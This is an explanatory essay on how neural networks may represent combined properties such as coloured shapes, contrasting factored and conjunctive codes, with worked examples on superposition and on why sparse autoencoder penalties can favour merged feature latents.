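# Factored codes and conjunction features: how neural networks may represent combinations of properties

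## Coloured shapes, features and sparse dictionaries

Factored codes and conjunctive codes are two ways a neural network can represent things that combine several properties. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its later layers work from. Suppose the inputs are pictures of coloured shapes. Colour and shape are factors, meaning attributes that vary independently of each other. In a factored code, the network has one representation for red and another for square, and it adds them to represent a red square. In a conjunctive code, it has a single representation for "red square" as a whole and a separate one for "red circle".

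Researchers want to know which of these codes a given network uses. They usually investigate with a sparse autoencoder, but its training can favour one of the codes regardless of which one the network uses.

### Four codes for fifteen objects

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways for a group of neurons to represent shapes of different colours. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, revisits them with artificial networks in mind. The example uses five colours and three shapes, which gives fifteen possible objects. Each neuron, or unit, is either on or off.

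The local code has fifteen units, one per object, and each object turns on only its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, a book chapter that shares its title with the later note, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe this as the most straightforward scheme. It is very flexible, although it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together by having both units on. A unit in the next layer can also pick out any set of objects, even though it can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. For example, it could fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

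The compositional code, which Thorpe called "semi-local", has one unit per colour and one per shape. That makes 5 + 3 = 8 units, with two on for any object. The green unit is on for every green object, so a later layer that has learned something about green can apply it to a shape it has rarely seen in that colour. But this code is less flexible, because a later unit can no longer respond only to black circles and white triangles. To do so, the weights for black and circle would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for white and triangle. The weights for black and triangle would have to add up to no more than the threshold, and so would those for white and circle. Both pairs of sums have the same total, black plus white plus circle plus triangle, so no choice of weights meets all four conditions.

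This code also has a problem with two objects at once. A red triangle next to a blue square turns on the units for red, blue, triangle and square, and so does a blue triangle next to a red square. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions the problem but sets it aside, treating such a scene as four features that happen to occur together.

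The dense code needs only 4 units, because four on/off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough to give each of the fifteen objects its own. A pattern can have all four units on, and the patterns for a red square and a red circle need not have anything in common. A later unit generally cannot use a weighted sum to pick out all the red objects, let alone an arbitrary set of objects.

Thorpe's last code mixes the two previous strategies. It represents colour and shape separately, but each colour or shape is a pattern over several units. For example, units A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square. Three on/off units have seven patterns besides all-off, which is enough for five colours, and two units have three, which is enough for three shapes. Five units could therefore in principle replace the compositional code's eight, as long as only one object is present at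 a time.

Olah argues that these codes differ along two dimensions, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from least to most distributed. Composition means that features stand for independent properties and combine to describe an object. Superposition means that there are more features than units, so the patterns for different features have to share units. The local code uses neither, the compositional code uses only composition, the dense code uses only superposition, and the mixed code uses some of each. Room is limited, so using more of one strategy leaves less room for the other, though the two can coexist when only a few features are ever active together.

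The amount of overlap between a code's patterns does not determine whether the code is factored or conjunctive. The local and dense codes are both conjunctive, since both assign a pattern to each colour-shape pair, but patterns overlap least in the local code and most in the dense one.

### Features as directions

Units in a real network take graded values, and many of them have no simple meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look at all the units of a layer together. If a layer has *d* units, its activations for one input form a vector, a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the units, like the pattern "A and B equally" for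 green.

A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature has a direction. Elhage and colleagues write the activation vector as a sum, with each feature's direction multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3 + \dots$$

Suppose that in a layer with three units, red has the direction (2, 0, 1) and square has the direction (0, 1, 1). If both are present at strength 1, the activation vector for a red square is their sum, (2, 1, 2). For real text, the sum has more terms. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal for the Wimbledon title. Its vector should contain separate contributions for tennis, each player, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive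 victory.

The claim that networks represent features in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration is that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, though, that a circle can also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features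 squeezed into one layer.

The results depend a good deal on which properties researchers look for. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then tried to use a weighted sum of its activations to read off whether each stone was black or white. According to Lee and colleagues, this worked poorly, with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers tried instead to read off whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. In those terms, "black" is a combination of whose stone it is and whose turn it is.

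*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) illustrates additive representation with an example in which the vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to roughly the vector for an image with both. This leaves the same question of grain open, because "pink ball" could equally have its own direction or be the sum of directions for pink and ball.

### Superposition with numbers

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. When two features lie along directions at right angles, increasing one does not change the reading of the other. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

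The smallest case stores two features in a single number *h*. Shi and colleagues let each feature be either 0 or 1 and set *h* to the first minus the second, so *h* is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because *h* is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in ten thousand.

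Recovering the two features correctly from *h* requires a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) recovers the second, each accounting for about 99% of the variation in its feature. The best linear function of *h* accounts for half, however rare the features are.

Two dimensions can hold three features at angles of 120° from one another. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If all three are present equally, they cancel to zero and nothing can recover them. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions,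 the networks kept only the two most important while features were common, and began to store extra ones in overlapping directions as features became rare.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features can have perpendicular directions that are both diagonal to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes would separate them completely.

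### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and there may be more of them than units, anyone interpreting a trained network has to find the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate model for finding them. It reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary.

In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the process starts with an activation vector *x* collected from one place in the network. An encoder subtracts a fixed offset, computes one weighted sum per entry in the dictionary, adds a learned constant to each, and applies the ReLU:

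$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The result *z* has one number for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE together with its direction. After training, most of these numbers are zero on any given input. A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction, a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, by that latent's activation, adds everything up and puts the offset back:

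$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Because the decoder is linear, the rebuilt vector has exactly the form that the linear representation hypothesis gives to activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on using latents, equal to their L1 norm (the sum of the activation sizes) times a weight λ that the researcher sets. Ideally the penalty would use L0, the number of active latents. If the activations of six latents are 0, 3, 0, 0, 1.5 and 0, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 4.5. L0 is hard to train on because it stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so the penalty uses L1, which changes smoothly. But L1 also falls when an active latent's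 activation gets smaller, so the penalty shrinks activations below the size that would reconstruct the vector best.

Gao and colleagues recommend TopK, in which the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training uses only reconstruction loss, with no sparsity penalty, because the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing *k*.

The resulting latents can be very specific. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the latent was active. No single neuron responded similarly; the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

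A latent does not necessarily correspond to a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues use separate words for the two because the method has to establish whether a given latent matches a feature. The number of latents also doesn't show how many features the network has, since the researcher sets that number before training.

### Two separate questions

The code a network uses can differ from the code in a dictionary trained on its activations, because an SAE is trained only on the activation vectors, without information about how the network produced them or what it does with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features, and they acknowledged that an SAE could in theory pick up structure that belongs to the training data and plays no part in how the network works. To check, they removed the Arabic latent's contribution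 and confirmed that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

The red square from earlier shows how the answers can differ. Its vector was (2, 1, 2), and the network made it by adding red to square. An SAE can rebuild the vector from two latents, one for each property, or from a single latent that points along (2, 1, 2), and the single latent gives a lower L0. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one latent at a time, but would reveal no structure. So a dictionary full of colour-shape pairs is weak evidence that the network stores pairs.

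Anyone listing what a model represents has to decide whether "red square" needs its own entry or follows from the entries for red and square. Thorpe's objects take fifteen entries if each combination is listed and eight if only the individual properties are. For fifty colours and thirty shapes, the counts are 1,500 and 80.

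## How a factored code differs from a conjunctive one

Under either code, every colour-shape pair has its own activation vector. Write *h*(*c*, *s*) for the vector that a network produces for colour *c* and shape *s*, averaged over anything else that varies, such as the object's position. Whatever the code, this vector splits into four parts:

$$h(c,s) = m + u_c + v_s + r_{cs}$$

Here *m* is the average vector over all the pairs. The colour part, $u_c$, is the average over all pairs with that colour, minus *m*. The shape part, $v_s$, is the average over all pairs with that shape, minus *m*. The interaction term, $r_{cs}$, is the pair's vector minus the other three parts.

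A single unit might have an activation of 5 for a red square, 3 for a red circle, and 2 for a blue square or blue circle. Its average across the four objects is 3. Red objects average 4, so red contributes +1, and squares average 3.5, so square contributes +0.5. The overall average and these two contributions add up to 4.5 for a red square, but the actual value is 5, which leaves an interaction of 0.5. The interaction arises because changing a circle to a square adds 2 when the object is red and nothing when it is blue. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes this kind of effect as a "difference-in-differences".

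Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, use the additive part of this formula to study CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The additive part can be split in many ways, because adding a vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves all the sums unchanged. The split becomes unique if the colour parts are required to sum to zero and the shape parts are too. The vector for red then describes red relative to the other colours in the set. They also prove that simple averages give the closest additive approximation to any set of vectors, measured by total squared distance. The interaction term is the difference between the vectors and this approximation. One of their examples combines three colours with "bike" and "house", and includes "green house", which has a meaning that "green" and "house" do not supply separately.

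A factored code has $r_{cs} = 0$ for every colour-shape pair, so changing a square to a circle shifts the activation vector by the same amount whatever the colour. A conjunctive code does not restrict $r_{cs}$, so each pair can have any vector, including one that is the sum of a colour part and a shape part.

### Counting dimensions

With *C* colours, the colour parts span at most *C* − 1 dimensions, because they sum to zero and so the last is determined by the others. Likewise, the parts for *S* shapes span at most *S* − 1. The interaction terms sum to zero across the shapes for each colour and across the colours for each shape, so only (*C* − 1)(*S* − 1) of them can be chosen freely.

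| Part | Dimensions | Five colours, three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | *C* − 1 | 4 |
| Shape | *S* − 1 | 2 |
| Interaction | (*C* − 1)(*S* − 1) | 8 |
| All three | *CS* − 1 | 14 |

So a factored code varies in at most (*C* − 1) + (*S* − 1) = 6 dimensions and a conjunctive code in at most 14. Thorpe's dense code is conjunctive but fits into four units, so a low dimension count is not enough to show that a code is factored. A factored code can also have fewer dimensions than its limit. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that linear functions can identify every value of *k* factors only if the vectors have at least *k* dimensions, however many values each factor has.

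For *N* factors, where factor *n* has $d_n$ values, the limits are a sum and a product:

$$\text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n - 1) \qquad\qquad \text{conjunctive: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1$$

If the coloured shapes also come in two sizes, the factored code has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 dimensions and the conjunctive code has 30 − 1 = 29. Of the 22 extra dimensions, 14 are for interactions between two factors and 8 are for interactions among all three. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formulas for networks that predict sequences, and reports that small transformers tend towards the factored form. For *N* three-state factors, the limits are 2*N* dimensions for the factored code and 3^*N* − 1 for the conjunctive code, or 10 and 242 for five factors.

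A factored code can lose information when a network has to track probabilities. Suppose a network has worked out that a hidden object is either a red square or a blue circle, with even odds. A factored code records even odds for the colour and even odds for the shape, exactly as it would if all four combinations of colour and shape were equally likely. It preserves all the information only when the factors are independent of each other given what the network has observed.

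### The interaction's share of the variance

A dimension count doesn't measure how large each part is. Suppose a conjunctive code represents fifteen equally common pairs with perpendicular unit vectors. The total variance is the average squared distance from the mean, *m*. Since *m* has squared length 1/15, the total variance is 1 − 1/15 = 14/15.

The three vectors for one colour have a mean with squared length 1/3, so the colour parts account for 1/3 − 1/15 = 4/15. The five vectors for one shape have a mean with squared length 1/5, so the shape parts account for 1/5 − 1/15 = 2/15. That leaves 8/15 for the interaction, and its share of the total is

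$$\frac{8/15}{14/15} = \frac{8}{14} \approx 57\%$$

So an additive approximation explains 43% of the variance in a code that has no separate features for colour or shape. In general, the interaction's share of the variance in such a code is (*C* − 1)(*S* − 1)/(*CS* − 1) for *C* colours and *S* shapes. This is about 95% for fifty colours and thirty shapes but only a third for two colours and two shapes, so anyone using the share as a measurement has to account for the size of the grid.

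### Codes between the extremes

The interaction can have any strength. Multiplying every $r_{cs}$ in the perpendicular code by ½ cuts the interaction's variance to a quarter and its share of the total variance from 57% to 25%. A network could also keep a factored code and add one direction that is active only for red squares, which takes seven dimensions instead of six. If the factors are colour, shape and size, a code could have interactions between colour and shape but none that involve size.

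Uselis and colleagues found intermediate codes in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models. The best additive fit explained 40–60% of the variance, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Brains seem to use intermediate codes too. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree.

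A code can also consist mostly of interaction. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two macaques as they learned that a blue square or a green diamond led to a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square did not. Early in learning, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and their interaction from the activity. Later, colour and shape became harder to read, but the interaction, which predicted the reward, did not. At its limit, this process would leave a single dimension containing only the interaction. That code would be as far from factored as possible, and it would have fewer dimensions than a factored code, which needs two for a two-by-two grid.

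### Two exact dictionaries for the same activations

Earlier, either two latents or a single one could rebuild the vector for a red square. The same choice exists for all fifteen pairs of a factored code. Set the dictionary's offset to *m*. One possible dictionary has eight directions, five for the colour parts and three for the shape parts, and uses two of them at a time. Another has fifteen directions, one for each sum of a colour part and a shape part, and uses one at a time:

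$$h(c,s) - m = u_c + v_s = d_{cs}$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct all fifteen vectors exactly, so reconstruction loss can't be used to choose between them. Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries by their size and their description length, the number of latents needed for one input. The factored dictionary does better on size (8 versus 15), while the conjunctive one does better on description length (1 versus 2).

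The fifteen-direction dictionary is exact only because each property is either fully present or absent. Suppose the vector for a washed-out red square had half the usual red part and all of the square part. It would no longer point along the "red square" direction, but the eight-direction dictionary could still rebuild it.

### What each code makes easy

A factored code has a place ready for combinations the network has never met. Earlier, red had the direction (2, 0, 1) and square had (0, 1, 1). Let blue be (0, 2, 0) and circle (1, 0, 2). The red square is then (2, 1, 2), the blue square (0, 3, 1) and the red circle (3, 0, 3). Those three are enough to locate the blue circle, because the shift from square to circle is the same for both colours:

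$$(0,3,1) + (3,0,3) - (2,1,2) = (1,2,2)$$

In a factored code, the representation of a blue circle is the sum of the representations of blue and circle. With five colours and three shapes, the representations of seven pairs therefore determine all fifteen: a starting pair, four that change only its colour and two that change only its shape. In a conjunctive code, we cannot infer anything certain about the fifteenth pair from the other fourteen, so a later layer that has learned to respond to red objects may fail on a red shape that was absent from its training.

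Uselis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of generalisation requires a factored code. They consider linear readouts that learn from some of the combinations, must then classify all of them correctly, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. If each factor has two values and training uses a standard method, the code must be additive, and changing different factors must shift it in perpendicular directions. The proof relies heavily on the requirement of identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Their measurements support the weaker claim that models with codes closer to additive were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

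A conjunctive code gives more flexibility to a linear reader, meaning any later unit or decoder that compares one weighted sum with a threshold. If the fifteen vectors are perpendicular, the reader can pick out any of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of pairs by giving a weight of 1 to each pair in the set and 0 to the rest, with the threshold at ½. With a factored code it can pick out only 4,718 sets, because for any two colours, the shapes it selects in one must include all the shapes it selects in the other.

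The set "black circles and white triangles only" breaks that rule, and the decomposition shows why the interaction is needed. Add the vectors for the two wanted pairs and subtract those for the two unwanted ones. Every *m*, colour part and shape part cancels:

$$h_{\text{black,circle}} + h_{\text{white,triangle}} - h_{\text{black,triangle}} - h_{\text{white,circle}}$$
$$= r_{\text{black,circle}} + r_{\text{white,triangle}} - r_{\text{black,triangle}} - r_{\text{white,circle}}$$

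To pick out this set, a reader needs weights that make the total positive, but in a factored code the total is zero. A network with a factored code can still pick out the set by adding a layer. If black and circle are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(black + circle − 1) is 1 only for a black circle.

A linear reader can also pick out all the red objects from a conjunctive code by adding up the units for red squares, red circles and red triangles. Olah warns that a linear probe for red would therefore succeed on Thorpe's local code, even though it makes little sense to say the code has a feature for red.

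A network can combine the advantages of both codes to some extent. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) treats four conditions as points in the space of neural activity. In a factored code, the points form a flat square or, more generally, a parallelogram. A decoder that learns one property from two corners then works on the other two, but no plane separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Moving the corners far enough out of the flat arrangement makes the diagonal pairs separable, and in simulations a wide range of such distortions still allowed good generalisation. Recordings from monkeys doing a learning task showed both generalisation and separability. When the distortion is small, however, the diagonal pairs are only slightly apart, so separating them is sensitive to noise.

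### Two objects at once

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate the binding problem with an image of a red square and a blue circle and another of a blue square and a red circle. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors of its objects. With the numbers above, the two scenes come out the same:

$$\text{red square} + \text{blue circle} = (2,1,2) + (1,2,2) = (3,3,4)$$
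$$\text{red circle} + \text{blue square} = (3,0,3) + (0,3,1) = (3,3,4)$$

In any code, the difference between the two sums is $r_{\text{red,square}} + r_{\text{blue,circle}} - r_{\text{red,circle}} - r_{\text{blue,square}}$. This is the same pattern of interaction terms that a linear reader needs to pick out black circles and white triangles. So if a linear reader can pick out red squares and blue circles but not red circles and blue squares, the two scenes must have different sums. But the sums can also differ when no linear reader can separate the pairs this way.

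Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for this problem in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They measured how similar its vectors were for different single objects. These similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from a factored code and 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive one. When the model searched for a target among several objects, its attention went mainly to those that shared a colour or shape with the target. This fits their explanation that overlapping codes cause binding errors. But the correlation does not show that the interaction is zero, because both expected patterns make each object most similar to itself and a mixed code could resemble either.

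The confusion arises when one vector has to hold the whole scene. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each image patch and a summary vector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found that the summary vector held less than half of the information about which objects were present, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. A network can also separate objects within one vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a scheme that multiplies each object's vector by a different matrix before adding the results, so a scene with objects *x* and *y* becomes *Ax* + *By*. Red in the first slot then has a different direction from red in the second. Each object can remain a sum of colour and shape, but every property now needs one direction per slot. Fifty colours, thirty shapes and two slots need 160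 directions, compared with 1,500 for all the colour-shape pairs.

Binding colour to shape directly calls for multiplication. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, defines the tensor product of two vectors as the list of all products of an entry from the first with an entry from the second. Vectors with *n* and *p* entries give a product with *np* entries. For red and square,

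$$(2,0,1) \otimes (0,1,1) = (0,2,2,\;0,0,0,\;0,1,1)$$

If a scene is the sum of its objects' tensor products, the difference between the two ambiguous scenes is (red − blue) ⊗ (square − circle). This difference is nonzero whenever the two colours have different vectors and the two shapes do too.

The tensor product is the general form of a conjunctive code. Let $e_c$ be a list of five numbers with a 1 for colour *c* and zeros elsewhere, and let $e_s$ be the same kind of list for the three shapes. Their product has fifteen entries and a single 1, which is Thorpe's local code. Any assignment of vectors to pairs is then a linear function of it:

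$$h(c,s) = W\,(e_c \otimes e_s)$$

The matrix *W* has fifteen columns, one for each colour-shape pair. In a conjunctive code the columns can be any vectors, but in a factored code each column must be the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

Smolensky's construction also covers colours and shapes that are patterns over many units. Write $a_c$ and $b_s$ for those patterns, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their averages. Multiplying out gives the same four parts as before, in the same order:

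$$a_c \otimes b_s = \bar a \otimes \bar b + (a_c - \bar a)\otimes \bar b + \bar a \otimes (b_s - \bar b) + (a_c - \bar a)\otimes(b_s - \bar b)$$

The main drawback is size, because binding two vectors of *n* numbers produces *n*² numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the result is usually projected back down to *n* dimensions, which allows approximate recovery of the original vectors. But *m* features can then produce up to *m*² pair directions for a dictionary to find, and many would be hard to learn because the pairs are rare. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a dictionary to find their features, but "inspiring architecture" might be too rare.

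## Why a sparsity penalty favours conjunctions

An SAE's dictionary can fill up with pairs of features even if the network stores no pairs. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that the L1 penalty can lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Till defines a "true feature" roughly as a direction that stands for one thing, affects what the network does, and does not break down into simpler directions. The sum of two true features need not be a true feature. Till also argues that these combinations can crowd rarer features out of the dictionary.

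### The cost of one pair

Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1, $f_1$ for red and $f_2$ for square, and represents a red square as $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with one latent for each property activates both at strength 1, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 2. An SAE with a single merged latent for the pair rebuilds the same vector:

$$f_1 + f_2 = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The fraction is the merged latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and √2 is the latent's activation. L0 is now 1 and L1 is about 1.41. The scaling matters because, without it, an SAE could halve its L1 by doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation.

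The same holds for any activation vector *x*. If every latent's direction has length 1, the sum of the activations can't be less than the length of *x*, and equals it only when every active latent points along *x*. So L1 is lowest for a latent that points along *x* itself, however many features *x* contains. For nine perpendicular features at strength 1, merging cuts L1 from 9 to 3. The reduction also depends on the angle between the features. Two features 60° apart have a sum of length 1.73, so merging them reduces L1 by 0.27. At 120° apart, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the sum has length 1 and merging reduces L1 by 1.

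Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, work out the effect on L0 over a whole dataset. Let *A* and *B* be features that are either on or off, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that both are on. With one latent for each, the average L0 is $p_A + p_B$. Now add a latent for the pair, and let the other two fire only when their feature occurs without the other. The average becomes

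$$p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

If a single unit represents the conjunction of two features and replaces their separate units when both are present, the average number of active units is lower as long as the features sometimes occur together, even by chance. For example, if each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

With coloured shapes, pair latents lower L0 on every input, because every object has both a colour and a shape. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, uses two colours and two shapes, so four latents can represent either the individual properties or all the pairs. The post concludes that an SAE will learn the pairs, even if the network's later layers read colour and shape separately.

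The saving is less certain when several values of each factor are present at once. If a vector contains three colours and three shapes, it contains both properties in each of nine colour-shape pairs. If all nine pair latents fire, L0 is 9, compared with 6 if each property has its own latent. Three pairs that use each property once would also add up to the vector, but the vector doesn't determine which of the six possible sets of pairs to use.

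### A merged latent in place of a rare feature

In Till's main example, a network has three features and the SAE has three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and occur sometimes alone and sometimes together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is rare. The SAE could give each feature its own latent, or use its latents for feature 1, feature 2 and the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

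Till makes the argument in words, but it is easy to put numbers on it using the standard loss, squared error plus λ times L1. Assume that the features are perpendicular, that each has strength 1 when present, and that λ is 0.2. If a vector of length *a* lies along a latent's direction and the latent has activation *z*, the loss is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a single feature has $a = 1$ and a loss of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Two features with separate latents have twice that loss, 0.38. If one merged latent represents both, $a$ is √2 and the loss is 0.283 − 0.01 = 0.273. A feature with no latent adds its full squared length, 1, to the loss.

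| What the input contains | Loss with a latent for each feature | Loss with a merged latent and none for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or 2 alone | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Features 1 and 2 together | 0.38 | 0.273 |
| Feature 3 (added to the rest) | 0.19 | 1 |

Merging therefore saves about 0.107 each time features 1 and 2 occur together, and losing feature 3 costs 0.81 each time it occurs. The merged dictionary has the lower total loss if

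$$\frac{p_{12}}{p_3} > \frac{0.81}{0.107} \approx 7.6$$

where $p_{12}$ is how often the pair occurs and $p_3$ is how often feature 3 does. If feature 3 is present on 1% of inputs, the pair needs to be present on about 8%. This compares only two dictionaries and does not prove that the merged one is the best of all, but it is enough to show that a dictionary with the three correct directions need not have the lowest loss.

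Someone inspecting the merged dictionary would find no trace of feature 3. The merged latent might still have a reasonable interpretation, and Till sees no obvious way to tell from the latents which ones are combinations.

### What the encoder has to do

These savings require the merged latent to fire only for the pair, and the other two latents to stay silent when it does. If all three fired on the pair, there would be no gain in sparsity. Till notes that the encoder therefore needs inhibitory weights, meaning negative ones, so that feature 2 suppresses the latent for feature 1 and vice versa. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the two features. Leaving aside the slight shrinkage from the penalty, an encoder that works is

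$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad z_{12} = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Feature 1 alone gives activations of 1, 0 and 0, and the pair gives 0, 0 and √2. Without the −1, the merged latent would respond to feature 1 alone, because the merged direction overlaps with each feature's own direction. A commenter on Till's post raised this problem, and another had already posted an encoder that solves it.

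But this solution works only if the features' strengths are nearly constant. Feature 1 alone at strength 2 gives the same $x_1 + x_2$ as the pair at strength 1, so the merged latent would fire in both cases. If both features have the same range of strengths, a ReLU encoder can separate the pair from single features only when the greatest strength is less than twice the smallest.

Merging is much easier when one feature never occurs without the other, as "bird" never occurs without "animal". The SAE then doesn't need a latent for "bird" without "animal", so it can use that latent for the merged feature without losing anything else. The merged latent only has to measure the strength of "bird", and "bird" has to suppress the "animal" latent. This works at any strength, as long as "animal" is at least as strong as "bird". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty falls steadily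 as the narrower feature's latent represents more of the broader feature. The paper calls this absorption because the latent for "animal" no longer fires on birds.

### When the two strengths vary

Real features seldom keep to fixed proportions. Suppose feature 1 has strength *a* and feature 2 has a smaller strength *b*, and both change from input to input. As with the washed-out red square, a single merged latent no longer points in the right direction, but a merged latent plus the latent for feature 1 can rebuild the vector exactly:

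$$a f_1 + b f_2 = \sqrt2\,b \cdot \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2} + (a-b) f_1$$

With separate latents, L1 is *a* + *b*. With the merged latent, it is √2 *b* + (*a* − *b*), which is lower by about 0.59*b*. For strengths of 2 and 1, L1 falls from 3 to 2.41. L0 is 2 either way, unless the strengths are equal. So when the strengths differ, an L1 penalty still favours adding the merged latent, but an L0 penalty does not.

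An ordinary SAE can't achieve this full saving, which requires the merged latent's activation to be √2 times the smaller of the two strengths. As feature 1 gets stronger, that activation should rise until feature 1 matches feature 2, then stay constant. The ReLU of a weighted sum keeps rising once it is above zero, so the encoder can only approximate this behaviour.

For a TopK SAE, the outcome depends on *k*, the number of latents that may fire. In Till's three-feature example with equal strengths, if *k* is 2, separate latents already reconstruct the pair perfectly, so merging them only adds error by losing feature 3. If *k* is 1, separate latents miss half of every pair, an error of 1. The merged latent removes that error but adds an error of 1 each time feature 3 occurs alone. Merging therefore gives a lower total error when the pair is more common than feature 3 alone, whereas with the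 L1 penalty the pair had to be 7.6 times as common as feature 3.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a more general result for when *k* is too low. In their worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. With the correct latents, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both features occur, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent points along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ instead, the error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.154.

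They also show that training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Suppose two features are present but only the first one's latent fires. Tilting that latent slightly towards the second feature recovers some of what is missing, and the error falls in proportion to the tilt. On all other inputs the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to its square, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error. The resulting latents are blends and, unlike Till's merged latent, need not fire only on the combination.

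The proof requires only that more than *k* features are sometimes present, not that they are correlated. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, however, latents blended correlated features but not uncorrelated ones. This may be because the model in the proof has no offset, while a trained SAE can use its offset to supply the average contribution of the features it leaves out.

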